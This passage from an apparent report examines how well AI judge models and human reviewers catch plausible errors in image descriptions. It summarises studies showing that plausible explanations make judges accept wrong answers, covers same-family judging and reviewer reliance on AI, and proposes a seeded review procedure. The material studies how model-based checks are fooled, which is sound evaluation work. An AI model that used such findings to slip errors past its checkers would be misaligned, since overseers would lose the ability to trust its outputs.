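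In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called JUPE to measure how explanations affect judge models' ratings. They kept the image, question and answer fixed and changed only the explanation. The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause hallucinations. GPT-5.4 mini got 84 right and 96 wrong. Without seeing the reference answers, fourteen judge models then rated each answer as definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. The researchers counted the first two ratings as rejections.

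Each explanation was 80 to 100 words long. Some were "plain" justifications, which argued for the answer after the fact, and others were the step-by-step reasoning GPT-5.4 mini had written while answering. Two versions were controls, one a generic passage about "key visual elements" that mentioned nothing specific, and the other the reasoning from a different question on the same kind of image. The table gives the average rejection rates.

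| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Generic passage | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Even without an explanation, the judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Adding a plain justification lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, and adding step-by-step reasoning lowered it by 13.8. With a plausible explanation, the judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers that they had rated "definitely incorrect" without one, compared with 10% with the generic passage.

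The judges also stopped rejecting many correct answers, so overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3% to between 56% and 57%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would miss most of the loss in error detection.

The starting rate is low because the questions are difficult. When the judges answered the main questions themselves, they averaged only 52% accuracy. On a separate set of easy questions, which they answered with 93% accuracy, they rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers shown without an explanation. Some of the reference answers may also be wrong, since only 93% were correct in a sample that people checked. Wrong reference answers would make the judges look worse in every row of the table, but they wouldn't explain the differences between rows.

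The effect varied greatly between judges. When shown an explanation, the eight open models rejected wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often. For four of the six commercial models, the rejection rate fell by 4 to 13 points. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected wrong answers more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7% with a plain justification. Cai and colleagues found a similar effect with the generic passage, so the content of the explanation seems to have made little difference to this model.

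### Discriminability and decision criterion

A high rejection rate for wrong answers doesn't make a good judge if the judge also rejects most of the correct ones. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology for analysing yes/no decisions, separates how well a judge tells right from wrong from how ready it is to accept an answer. If *W* is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and *R* is the share of right answers that it rejects, the two measures are:

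discriminability: *d′* = *z*(*W*) − *z*(*R*)

decision criterion: *c* = ½ [*z*(*W*) + *z*(*R*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about −1.3 for 10% and about 1.3 for 90%. A judge that rejects right and wrong answers equally often has a *d′* of 0, and a judge with a higher *d′* separates them better. A judge with a lower *c* accepts more answers of both kinds.

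The table applies the formulas to some of the rates that Cai and colleagues report.

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, no explanation | 66.7% | 60.7% | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no explanation | 61.5% | 9.5% | 1.60 | −0.51 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, no explanation | 43.8% | 27.4% | 0.44 | −0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, plain justification | 26.0% | 9.5% | 0.67 | −0.98 |

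When shown no explanation, Qwen3-VL-2B rejected a higher share of wrong answers than any of the other 13 judges, but it rejected correct answers almost as often, so its verdicts were nearly useless for telling them apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected slightly fewer wrong answers but was a far better judge. Seeing an explanation made Qwen3-VL-32B much more willing to accept answers. It then caught far fewer errors, although its ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones didn't fall and may have risen.

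Most of the other judges showed a similar shift. On average, *c* fell by 0.39 with a plain justification and by 0.45 with step-by-step reasoning, and it fell for 12 of the 14 judges. The average change in *d′* was less than 0.1 and could be due to chance. The explanations therefore made the judges more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, without making them worse at telling the two apart.

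If the second model approves answers too readily, a user can set a stricter threshold, for example by accepting only answers rated "definitely correct", though this will also reject more correct answers. Changing the threshold can't make up for a poor ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

### Text that fits and text that doesn't

The judges' verdicts depended heavily on whether the reasoning fitted the answer. They rejected 74.5% of wrong answers when the reasoning came from another question, compared with 28.6% when it fitted. But they also rejected 54% of correct answers paired with unrelated reasoning. The mismatch made them more likely to reject an answer whether or not it was right, and discriminability hardly changed.

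This resembles a check against context, which catches "giraffe" but not "bicycle". However, JUPE varies how well the explanation supports the answer, not how well the answer suits the scene, so it doesn't show whether a judge is more likely to accept "bicycle" than "giraffe" for the refrigerator. To test that, one would show the same judge both names for the same photograph, without any explanation.

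The judges did use the images to some extent. When Cai and colleagues repeated the test on 11 judges with a blank picture in place of the real one, the gap between the rejection rates for wrong and correct answers, without explanations, shrank from 17 points to 6. A careful judge would reject every answer about a blank picture, since nothing in it supports one. But when the answers came with plain justifications, the judges accepted 63% of the wrong ones and 70% of the correct ones, so the text alone was enough for them to accept many answers.

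### When the wrong answer is another object in the picture

Another of the team's tests is closer to the crew's problem. It has 120 questions about photographs of everyday scenes, each with a correct answer and a wrong one. A model picked the most plausible of the other objects in the picture as the wrong answer, and people checked the choice. Such an answer is like saying "bicycle" when there is a bicycle next to the refrigerator.

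Twelve judges rejected 73.0% of these wrong answers and 13.7% of the correct ones when the answers came without an explanation. With a plain justification, the rates were 57.5% and 4.0%. The next table applies these rates to a system that gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong.

| | No judge | Judge sees the answer only | Judge also sees a justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 100 | 27 | 43 |
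| Correct answers accepted | 900 | 777 | 864 |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 10% | 3.4% | 4.7% |

When the judge doesn't see the justification, it lets through about 16 fewer errors but rejects 87 more correct answers. If a person must review every rejected answer, the crew might reasonably prefer to show the judge the justification. Under the scoring used earlier for abstention, hiding it is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 5.6 times the credit for a correct one.

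The rejection rate for wrong answers fell further, to 50.3%, when the researchers drew a red box around the object named in the answer and told the judge that this was the evidence. The box correctly located the named object even when the answer was wrong, but it did not show that the question was about that object. A system that checks the answer "bicycle" by finding a bicycle in the picture could be misled in the same way.

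The justifications affected the strongest judges much less here. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost at most 4.2 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still rejected 90.8% of the wrong answers. The open models lost about 20 points on average. All the wrong answers in this test were plausible, so it can't measure how much harder they were to reject than implausible ones.

### Judging answers from the same family of models

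If models from the same developer share expectations, a judge should be worse at catching errors by its own developer's models. Cai and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash answer the main questions, and gave eight judges 50 of its wrong answers and 50 of its correct ones. Compared with the results for GPT-5.4 mini's answers, these results give some evidence of shared errors on images. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge rejected when the answers came without explanations.

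| Judge | Wrong answers by GPT-5.4 mini | Wrong answers by Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.7% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 42.0% |
| Average of four Qwen and Gemma judges | 46.7% | 49.0% |

The four Qwen and Gemma judges rejected wrong answers from the two sets at about the same rate. Both GPT judges rejected fewer of the wrong answers from a GPT model, and both Gemini judges rejected fewer of those from a Gemini model. The GPT and Gemini judges also rejected fewer correct answers from their own family, as one would expect if a judge tends to accept answers it would have given itself.

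The samples are small, so each difference has a margin of error of about 15 to 17 points, and only the one for Gemini 3.1 Pro is clearly larger than chance would produce. But all four differences are in the same direction, and choosing a judge from a different developer has little downside. GPT-5.4 mini checking its own work was the least effective combination, with a rejection rate of 17.7%.

A different developer is no guarantee of different expectations about streets, since many companies train their models on similar photographs.

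### Safeguards for judges

Cai and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of explanations by adding one sentence to the judge's instructions. The table gives the averages for ten judges that saw step-by-step reasoning with each answer.

| Added instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 9.8% |
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.8% | 13.7% |
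| Work out your own answer first | 26.8% | 11.2% |
| Warning that the explanation may be persuasive | 24.8% | 11.0% |
| Warning that the explanation may bias you | 24.3% | 10.9% |
| Summarize the explanation first | 22.8% | 10.5% |
| *No explanation shown* | *40.2%* | *22.5%* |

None of the instructions restored the rejection rate for wrong answers to what it was when the judges saw no explanation. Asking the judges to be conservative worked best, but most of the average gain came from two models. The rejection rate rose from 27.1% to 50.0% for Gemma 3-12B and from 40.6% to 62.5% for Gemma 3-4B, although Gemma 3-4B also began to reject half of the correct answers. The other eight judges gained about 3 percentage points on average.

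Some instructions helped one judge and harmed another. Summarizing the explanation before judging raised Gemini 3 Flash's rate from 30.2% to 40.6%, the same as when it saw no explanation, but lowered Gemma 3-27B's from 32.3% to 16.7%. A user would have to test any such instruction on their chosen judge, with both correct and wrong answers.

The commercial judges ran with the least reasoning their services allowed, so more reasoning might help them. It didn't help the six open judges that the researchers asked to reason before giving a verdict. Even with no explanation to mislead them, those judges rated wrong answers more favourably than they had without reasoning, at 62 instead of 56 on a scale from 0 to 100.

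For the same six judges, a plain justification raised the rating of wrong answers by 14 points when the answer and justification were in separate fields, and by 23 points when they formed a single response. Most models write a single response, so forwarding the whole text to a judge is the less safe option. Extracting the name and sending it alone takes little work and removes the explanation. These results also support this approach more strongly than any of the added sentences, as long as the user can accept more rejections of correct answers.

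### Finding where the error is

A judge that can point to the faulty word or step is more useful than one that only rejects the answer, because it shows a person what to compare with the image. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 27 teams built systems to do this. Each system received an image, a prompt and a response in English, French, Italian or Chinese, and had to mark the characters in the response that were wrong and assign each marked passage to one of five types: invention (something not in the image), mischaracterization (something visible but wrongly described), misread text, a wrong count, or other. A false affirmation would usually be an invention, and a substitution such as "bicycle" for the refrigerator would usually be a mischaracterization.

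One of the scores is the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. Suppose the response is "A bicycle leaning against the wall", and the annotators marked only "bicycle". If the system marks "bicycle leaning", 7 of the 15 characters overlap, and the score is 0.47. The best scores averaged 0.51 over the four languages. Such an average can come from many slightly inaccurate markings or from a mixture of perfect ones and complete misses.

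The competition also measured how well the systems' scores for each character correlated with the annotators' markings. The best average correlation was 0.58, but it fell to 0.46 when the type of error had to match too. Systems therefore sometimes found an error without identifying its type. Depending on the language, they also found no errors in 31% to 46% of the responses, compared with only 16% to 26% for the annotators.

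Some teams' detectors used only the text. One, from the team USP, scored 0.28 for overlap in English, compared with 0.49 for the best English system and 0.16 for a baseline that marked nothing. A text-only detector trained on thousands of annotated responses can learn which kinds of statement tend to be wrong, but it can't determine whether the object in a particular photograph is a bicycle. Part of a detector's score may therefore come from errors that a check against context would also catch.

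*MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can diagnose faulty reasoning about images. GPT-5 wrote reasoning with exactly one error per example, and 1,997 examples remained after experts checked them. The questions came mostly from tests of science, mathematics and chart reading. Of the errors, 44% involved wrong knowledge, 32% wrong perception of the image, 12% a misunderstood question and 12% faulty logic.

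In one version of the task, the model was told that there was an error and had to name its type. In the other, it could also answer that there was no error.

| Model | Type named correctly, error announced | Type named correctly, error not announced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 66.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.3% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 43.0% | 36.9% |
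| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 18.1% |

Human experts scored between 76% and 90% when they knew there was an error. A model that always answered "knowledge error" would have scored 44%, more than the last two models in the table. The results tables break down accuracy by subject instead of type of error, so they don't show whether perceptual errors are harder for models to diagnose than other errors. The benchmark also contains no correct reasoning, so it can't measure false alarms and wouldn't penalize a judge that flagged everything as wrong.

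In a smaller experiment, Shi and colleagues found that models were better at diagnosing errors in questions they could answer themselves. GPT-5.2 correctly answered 87.0% of the original questions where it had identified the type of error, and 71.5% where it hadn't. A judge is therefore more likely to miss an error on a question it would also have got wrong.

In the other experiment, models answered the original question after seeing the faulty reasoning, and their accuracy didn't fall. On 200 questions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview went from 81.0% to 82.5% and GPT-5.2 from 80.0% to 80.5%. If the prompt told the models that the reasoning was wrong, that alone could explain the result. Otherwise, the result suggests that faulty text influences a model less when it has to produce its own answer than when it has to judge someone else's.

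It is safer for the crew to ask a model from another developer "What is against the wall?" without showing it the first answer, the explanation or the resident's note. The crew then opens the photograph if the two answers differ. If the street setting leads both models to wrongly answer "bicycle", the answers will match and nobody will open the photograph.

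## Having people check answers

A person reviewing a model's answers can look at the photograph again, ask for a better one or go and see the object. But people, like models, expect bicycles on streets, so they can miss the same errors that a second model misses. How many they miss depends largely on whether they can see the photograph and whether they decide what it shows before reading the model's answer.

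### What people overlook when a mistake fits

In 1981, the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" In the Bible, Noah took the animals. The participants read the questions aloud and knew that some might contain a mistake. About four in five still answered "two", although they showed afterwards that they knew the right name. People readily notice the mistake when the question names Nixon instead of Moses.

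Moses is a plausible name in a question about the ark, just as a bicycle is a plausible object in a street scene. The experiment shows that people can know the right answer and still not notice a wrong one that is close enough. It doesn't show how often a reviewer would miss "bicycle", because the participants were thinking about the number of animals, not the name. They were more like a reviewer reading a long description that mentions the bicycle in passing. A reviewer whose only task is to check the object's name has a better chance of noticing the error.

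In another experiment from 1981, William Brewer and James Treyens had people wait 35 seconds in a graduate student's office, then took them to another room and asked what the office had contained. Of the 30 people who wrote down what they remembered, 29 listed the desk and only eight listed the skull. Nine listed books, although the office had none.

This was a test of memory, so it doesn't show that people see books while looking at a room without any. But a reviewer who glances at a photograph and then turns to the answer on another screen is also relying on memory, and may remember a bicycle that wasn't there because the photograph showed a street. The photograph should stay in view until the reviewer has decided.

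### Three reviewing situations

| Reviewer's situation | Check that it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the image and has time to judge it | Against the image | The object may be unclear, or the reviewer may be looking for something else |
| Sees the image but relies on the model's answer | Against the image, though often only against context in practice | The reviewer may accept the answer without looking properly |
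| Can't see the image | Against context, sometimes with help from touch, another photograph or another person | A wrong answer may fit everything else the person knows |

People can do very well when they compare an answer with a clear image. In the SugarCrepe test, they rejected every wrong caption that mentioned a different object. But even experts can overlook something large if they are looking for something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a study in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it.

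For the waste-collection crew, this is a reason to ask a reviewer "What is against the wall?" instead of "Is there a bicycle?" A reviewer looking for a bicycle may find one farther along the wall and never consider the refrigerator.

### Reviewers who rely on the model

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives the clearest figures on reliance. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

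| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All the radiologists had the images in front of them, so having an image to check against didn't ensure that they checked effectively. The comparison is between correct and wrong suggestions, so part of the gap may reflect help from the correct ones. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study that compared readers with and without detection software, in which wrong prompts from the software led readers to miss cancers they had found without it.

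Warnings may not solve the problem. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* says that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even when researchers had told them the system was unreliable. The problem does not seem to be limited to AI advice, either. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which *Source-Dependent Deference* also describes, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the readers less accurate under either label, which suggests that seeing any answer first can mislead a reviewer.

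Training can help people resist a wrong answer. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each description came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which either agreed with expert opinion or differed by 33 to 80 percentage points from the estimate that did.

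With wrong estimates, the ten early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 45.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% when the estimates were right. For cases of cancer, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The ten advanced residents' accuracy hardly changed, at 89.3% with wrong estimates and 90.7% with right ones. Their median confidence in the estimates fell from 5 to 1 on a five-point scale when the estimates were wrong, while the early-stage residents' confidence fell only from 4 to 3.

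These residents read text instead of viewing scans, so the study tests whether people can weigh a wrong estimate against a written description, not whether they look carefully at an image. An ordinary reviewer knows what a refrigerator looks like as well as an advanced resident knows the signs of cancer. That knowledge might protect the reviewer if the photograph is clear, but it would help less if the object is only a dim shape.

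Not every study has found harm. In the pilot study *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), radiologists worked from simulated AI draft reports, some containing deliberate errors, a setup closer to everyday review. The drafts made reporting faster without reducing accuracy. The researchers call for a large trial with drafts from a real system.

These results mostly group all wrong suggestions together, so they don't show whether reviewers miss believable errors more often than obvious ones. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment that comes closer to testing this, 36 programmers worked with an AI agent whose code was correct, failed visibly or contained a silent defect, a fault that nothing on the screen revealed. Participants were often highly confident while missing silent defects. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have exposed the fault, and others saw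 evidence of it but misinterpreted it. A reviewer who confirms that a photograph shows a street and that bicycles belong there is also running a general check, since both would be true whether or not the object was a bicycle.

Reviewers' confidence is also a poor measure of whether a review process works. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for checking an AI agent's work, which showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change.

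Reviewers may also become less careful with a system whose errors seem excusable. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) describes three experiments in which participants rated an AI that had to detect people near railway tracks. They rated it about 12 points lower when it missed someone who was easy to see than when it missed someone who was hard to see. The difference may partly reflect danger or the order of the images. Still, if people lose less trust in a system when its errors are plausible, they may check it less, even when it is wrong just as often.

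### Checking without sight

Blind and low-vision users can often check a description only against its context, which does catch random errors. For example, blind people recognize "accordion" as a mistake in a description of a kitchen, according to work cited in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025). But they would not suspect a mistake if the description mentioned a microwave that wasn't there.

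People don't always doubt a description, even when it doesn't match its context. In 2017, MacLeod and colleagues studied how blind people used automatic captions for pictures on Twitter, first with six people and then with 100 in an online experiment. When a caption didn't match the text of the post, participants often invented details to reconcile the two, so the context that should have exposed the error ended up supporting it. For example, someone who reads a post about a street market with a caption about a bicycle might suppose that the seller had arrived on one. Participants were more likely to blame the caption when its wording stressed the chance of error.

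*Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) measured how many errors people found when they could also touch the objects. Twelve blind and low-vision participants used a phone app to identify 15 groceries at home, then repeated the task. They knew which products were in the set. After each answer, they said whether they thought the app was right.

The app was right 76% of the time and made about seven mistakes per person over the 30 trials. Participants found 49% of the mistakes on average, though this varied widely between people. They rejected a correct answer less than once per person on average. On the second attempt they decided faster but didn't find a significantly different share of the mistakes.

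The researchers attribute many of the missed errors to products that feel alike, such as cans of Coca-Cola and Diet Coke. Users checked the app's answers by touch, as a sighted reviewer would by looking. They could feel that a can wasn't a bag of crisps, but couldn't tell apart two cans that felt the same. The app could name only products from the set, so the study didn't include answers as far-fetched as "giraffe". The 49% can't be assumed to hold for scene errors or for objects that the user can't reach.

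In interviews before the task, participants discussed 20 cases of a person using a particular app, and in nine of them the person never checked the results. One said of a banknote reader, "if it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it". This trust can be sensible if the user has found the app dependable, but it leaves plausible errors unchecked.

People who do check have developed several tactics. In *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people, who described:

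- trying an app on familiar things where a mistake would do little harm
- using touch and other non-visual skills
- asking sighted people, but choosing carefully when to involve them
- comparing the results of several apps or devices

Touching the refrigerator or asking a sighted person gives the user new evidence about it. Trying the app on familiar things shows what kinds of mistakes the app makes, but not whether this answer is one of them. Another app may make the same mistake from the same photograph.

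Poor photo quality makes the problem harder. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 1,859 product photographs taken by blind and low-vision people. The best model was 98% accurate on photographs without quality problems, 75% accurate on blurred, rotated or badly framed ones, and 69% accurate when a photograph had more than one such problem. As in the Bayes example, expectation influences the answer more when the visual evidence is poor, and here the users are the people least able to notice the resulting errors.

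Reading a model's explanation can't replace looking at the image. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) notes that in earlier studies, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this can happen. A model answered that a photograph showed noon and cited a clock and the shadows as evidence. The correct answer was afternoon, and the explanation never mentioned the time on the clock.

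He and colleagues tested several scores that might warn a user about such explanations. One came from Vera, the program that rates how plausible a statement is. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score was only 0.011 higher for explanations of correct answers than for explanations of wrong ones. Another score, Visual Fidelity, breaks an explanation into yes/no questions about visible details, has a second model answer them from the image, and reports the share of details confirmed. Its average was 0.106 higher for explanations of correct answers. Multiplying Visual Fidelity by a score for how well the explanation ruled out other answers raised the difference to 0.161.

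The researchers then had people judge the model's answers, half of them wrong, without seeing the images. On one set of multiple-choice questions, showing the combined score with the explanation raised people's accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced how often they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. A user who can't see an image can therefore benefit when a second model checks the answer against the image, unless that model makes the same mistake.

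### Showing people where descriptions differ

Chen and colleagues tested a more direct way to reveal doubtful claims. They recruited 15 blind and low-vision people and chose nine images with matching questions. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each described every image three times.

Each participant saw three images with a single description, three with a list of all nine descriptions, and three with one merged description and a summary of where the nine agreed and disagreed. They had up to four minutes per image to point out claims that seemed false, impossible to verify or merely opinion. They also rated how reliable the descriptions seemed.

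| Result | One description | List of nine | Summary of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False claims correctly flagged (total) | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Unverifiable claims correctly flagged (total) | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Claims wrongly flagged as false or unverifiable (total) | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Excluding opinions and irrelevant remarks, 88% of the flags people raised with the summary were justified, compared with 78% with the single description, so the summary didn't just make people suspicious of everything. Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred seeing variations to a single description.

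People flagged 4.9 times as many claims, but they may not have caught 4.9 times the share of errors, because nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and probably more false ones. The results don't include how many false claims participants missed, so we can't calculate a catch rate from them. The researchers also chose images that were likely to produce disagreement, which gave the method more disagreement to use than ordinary photographs would.

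The method does little to reveal an error that the models share, because inconsistency was the reason for 96% of the flags with the list and 94% with the summary. If all nine descriptions call the refrigerator a bicycle, nothing is inconsistent, and "bicycle" goes into the list of things the models agree on. One participant said that this list made her feel "pretty secure" about its contents. For a shared plausible error, the summary could therefore be worse than a single description. Nine matching answers also seem like more evidence than they are, because each model contributes three of them.

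A direct test would include photographs for which all nine descriptions contain the same wrong name, and compare how often people believe that name with and without the summary. Until someone runs such a test, users should take disagreement among the descriptions as a reason for doubt, but not agreement as proof.

Taking another photograph is a more useful check than trying another model, because it can change both the visual evidence and the scene. When the grocery app answered "Don't know", Hong and Kacorri's participants turned the object to show another side 119 times and moved it somewhere else 23 times. A model that labels a carton as milk beside a refrigerator may label it differently on a bare table. If something is too heavy to move, like the refrigerator, the user can take a closer picture from another side. However, these participants were responding to "Don't know", and a confident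 wrong answer such as "bicycle" doesn't prompt the user to take another picture.

### A review procedure for plausible errors

A sighted reviewer can do more. The following procedure is for the crew's question about what is against the wall, and it tries to stop the model's answer from influencing the person who checks it:

1. **Answer first.** The reviewer sees the photograph and the question, but not the model's answer or the resident's note, and names the object.
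2. **Point to it.** The reviewer clicks on the object that they named.
3. **Compare.** A program compares the two names. If they differ, a second person opens the photograph and must mark the region that supports whichever answer they accept. If nothing in the photograph settles the question, they ask for a new one.
4. **Seed the queue.** The organizer mixes in photographs with known plausible errors and counts how many the reviewers catch.

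The finding that a wrong suggestion misleads even experienced readers is a reason to have reviewers answer before they see the model's answer. None of the experiments above tests this on plausible errors, and it can't remove the reviewer's own expectations about streets.

Pointing helps when the picture contains a real bicycle next to the refrigerator, because it shows which object the reviewer meant. The reviewer, not the model, should draw the mark. When Cai and colleagues drew a box around the object named in a wrong answer, judge models became more likely to accept the answer, and a box might affect people the same way. The answer "There is no refrigerator" gives the reviewer nothing to point to, so the reviewer should list the large objects in the photograph instead.

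The seeds measure how well the first three steps work. Each one pairs a photograph of a known object with a wrong name that suits the scene, recorded as if the model had given it. Seeds can come from the model's own past errors, if someone found those errors by carefully checking a random sample. Errors that ordinary reviewers had caught would be too easy. The reviewers mustn't know which items are seeds, and the organizer has to remove the seeds before the results reach the crew.

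Radiology researchers used a similar method in *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*. A resident inserted errors into 100 reports, and board-certified radiologists then decided together which ones to keep. The final set had 397 errors and included 20 reports without any. The crew should likewise have two people confirm that each seeded name is wrong but believable.

Items without errors are necessary because reviewers raise false alarms. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists checked reports without knowing where the errors were. They logged 4.2 errors per reading in reports with five to seven inserted errors, and 0.1 in reports with none. They judged 71% of the invented findings they logged to be insignificant, although the researchers had meant every inserted error to matter. Someone who knows the crew's work should therefore judge which seeded errors would lead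 to a wrong decision.

The share of errors that people catch in a test applies only to the kinds of error tested. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues with 200 reports that contained omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior readers caught 80.0%. Both figures include spelling mistakes, so neither can safely be applied to plausible errors about what an image shows.

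### Correcting an audit with the catch rate

Suppose the crew reviews 2,000 answers and adds 100 seeds. The reviewers catch 60 of the seeds, so the catch rate for plausible errors is 60%. Among the real answers, they catch 48 plausible errors. The estimated total is the number caught divided by the catch rate:

48 / 0.60 = 80 plausible errors

About 32 wrong answers therefore remain among those that passed. If the crew had used a 90% catch rate measured on random errors, they would have estimated 53 wrong answers in total, with only about five remaining.

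Because both counts are subject to chance, the number remaining could be anywhere from about 13 to 51. More seeds would narrow this range, but only to a point, because the 48 real errors are also a small sample.

Unrealistic seeds can cause a larger mistake. If the real errors are harder to spot than the seeds and reviewers catch only 40% of them, the true total is 120 and 72 remain. Too many seeds can have the same effect by making reviewers more alert than usual, especially when real errors are rare. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* found hallucinations in 17.4% of one model's reports but only 0.3% of another's. With the second model, 100 seeds among 2,000 reports would outnumber the reports with real hallucinations by more than 16 to 1.

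The table estimates the cost of the crew's review, using invented but reasonable times.

| Step | Assumed time | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Name the object before seeing the model's answer | 12 seconds for each of 2,000 answers | 6.7 hours |
| Point to the object | 4 seconds for each of 2,000 answers | 2.2 hours |
| Prepare and review 100 seeds | 3 minutes, plus 16 seconds of review, for each seed | 5.4 hours |
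| Settle 270 disagreements, including those over seeds | 1 minute for each disagreement | 4.5 hours |
| **Whole procedure** | | **18.8 hours** |

This comes to about 34 seconds per real answer. For comparison, the fastest human reader in the test by Gertz and colleagues took 25.1 seconds per report, at a cost of $0.42. Checking only whether the crew's 2,000 answers suit the scene would take about 1.7 hours, at three seconds each, but would catch almost none of the plausible errors. The full procedure takes 17 hours longer and catches 48 of them, or one for every 21 extra minutes. If each wrong answer sends out a vehicle that can't carry a refrigerator and wastes an hour of the crew's time, the procedure saves more time than it takes.
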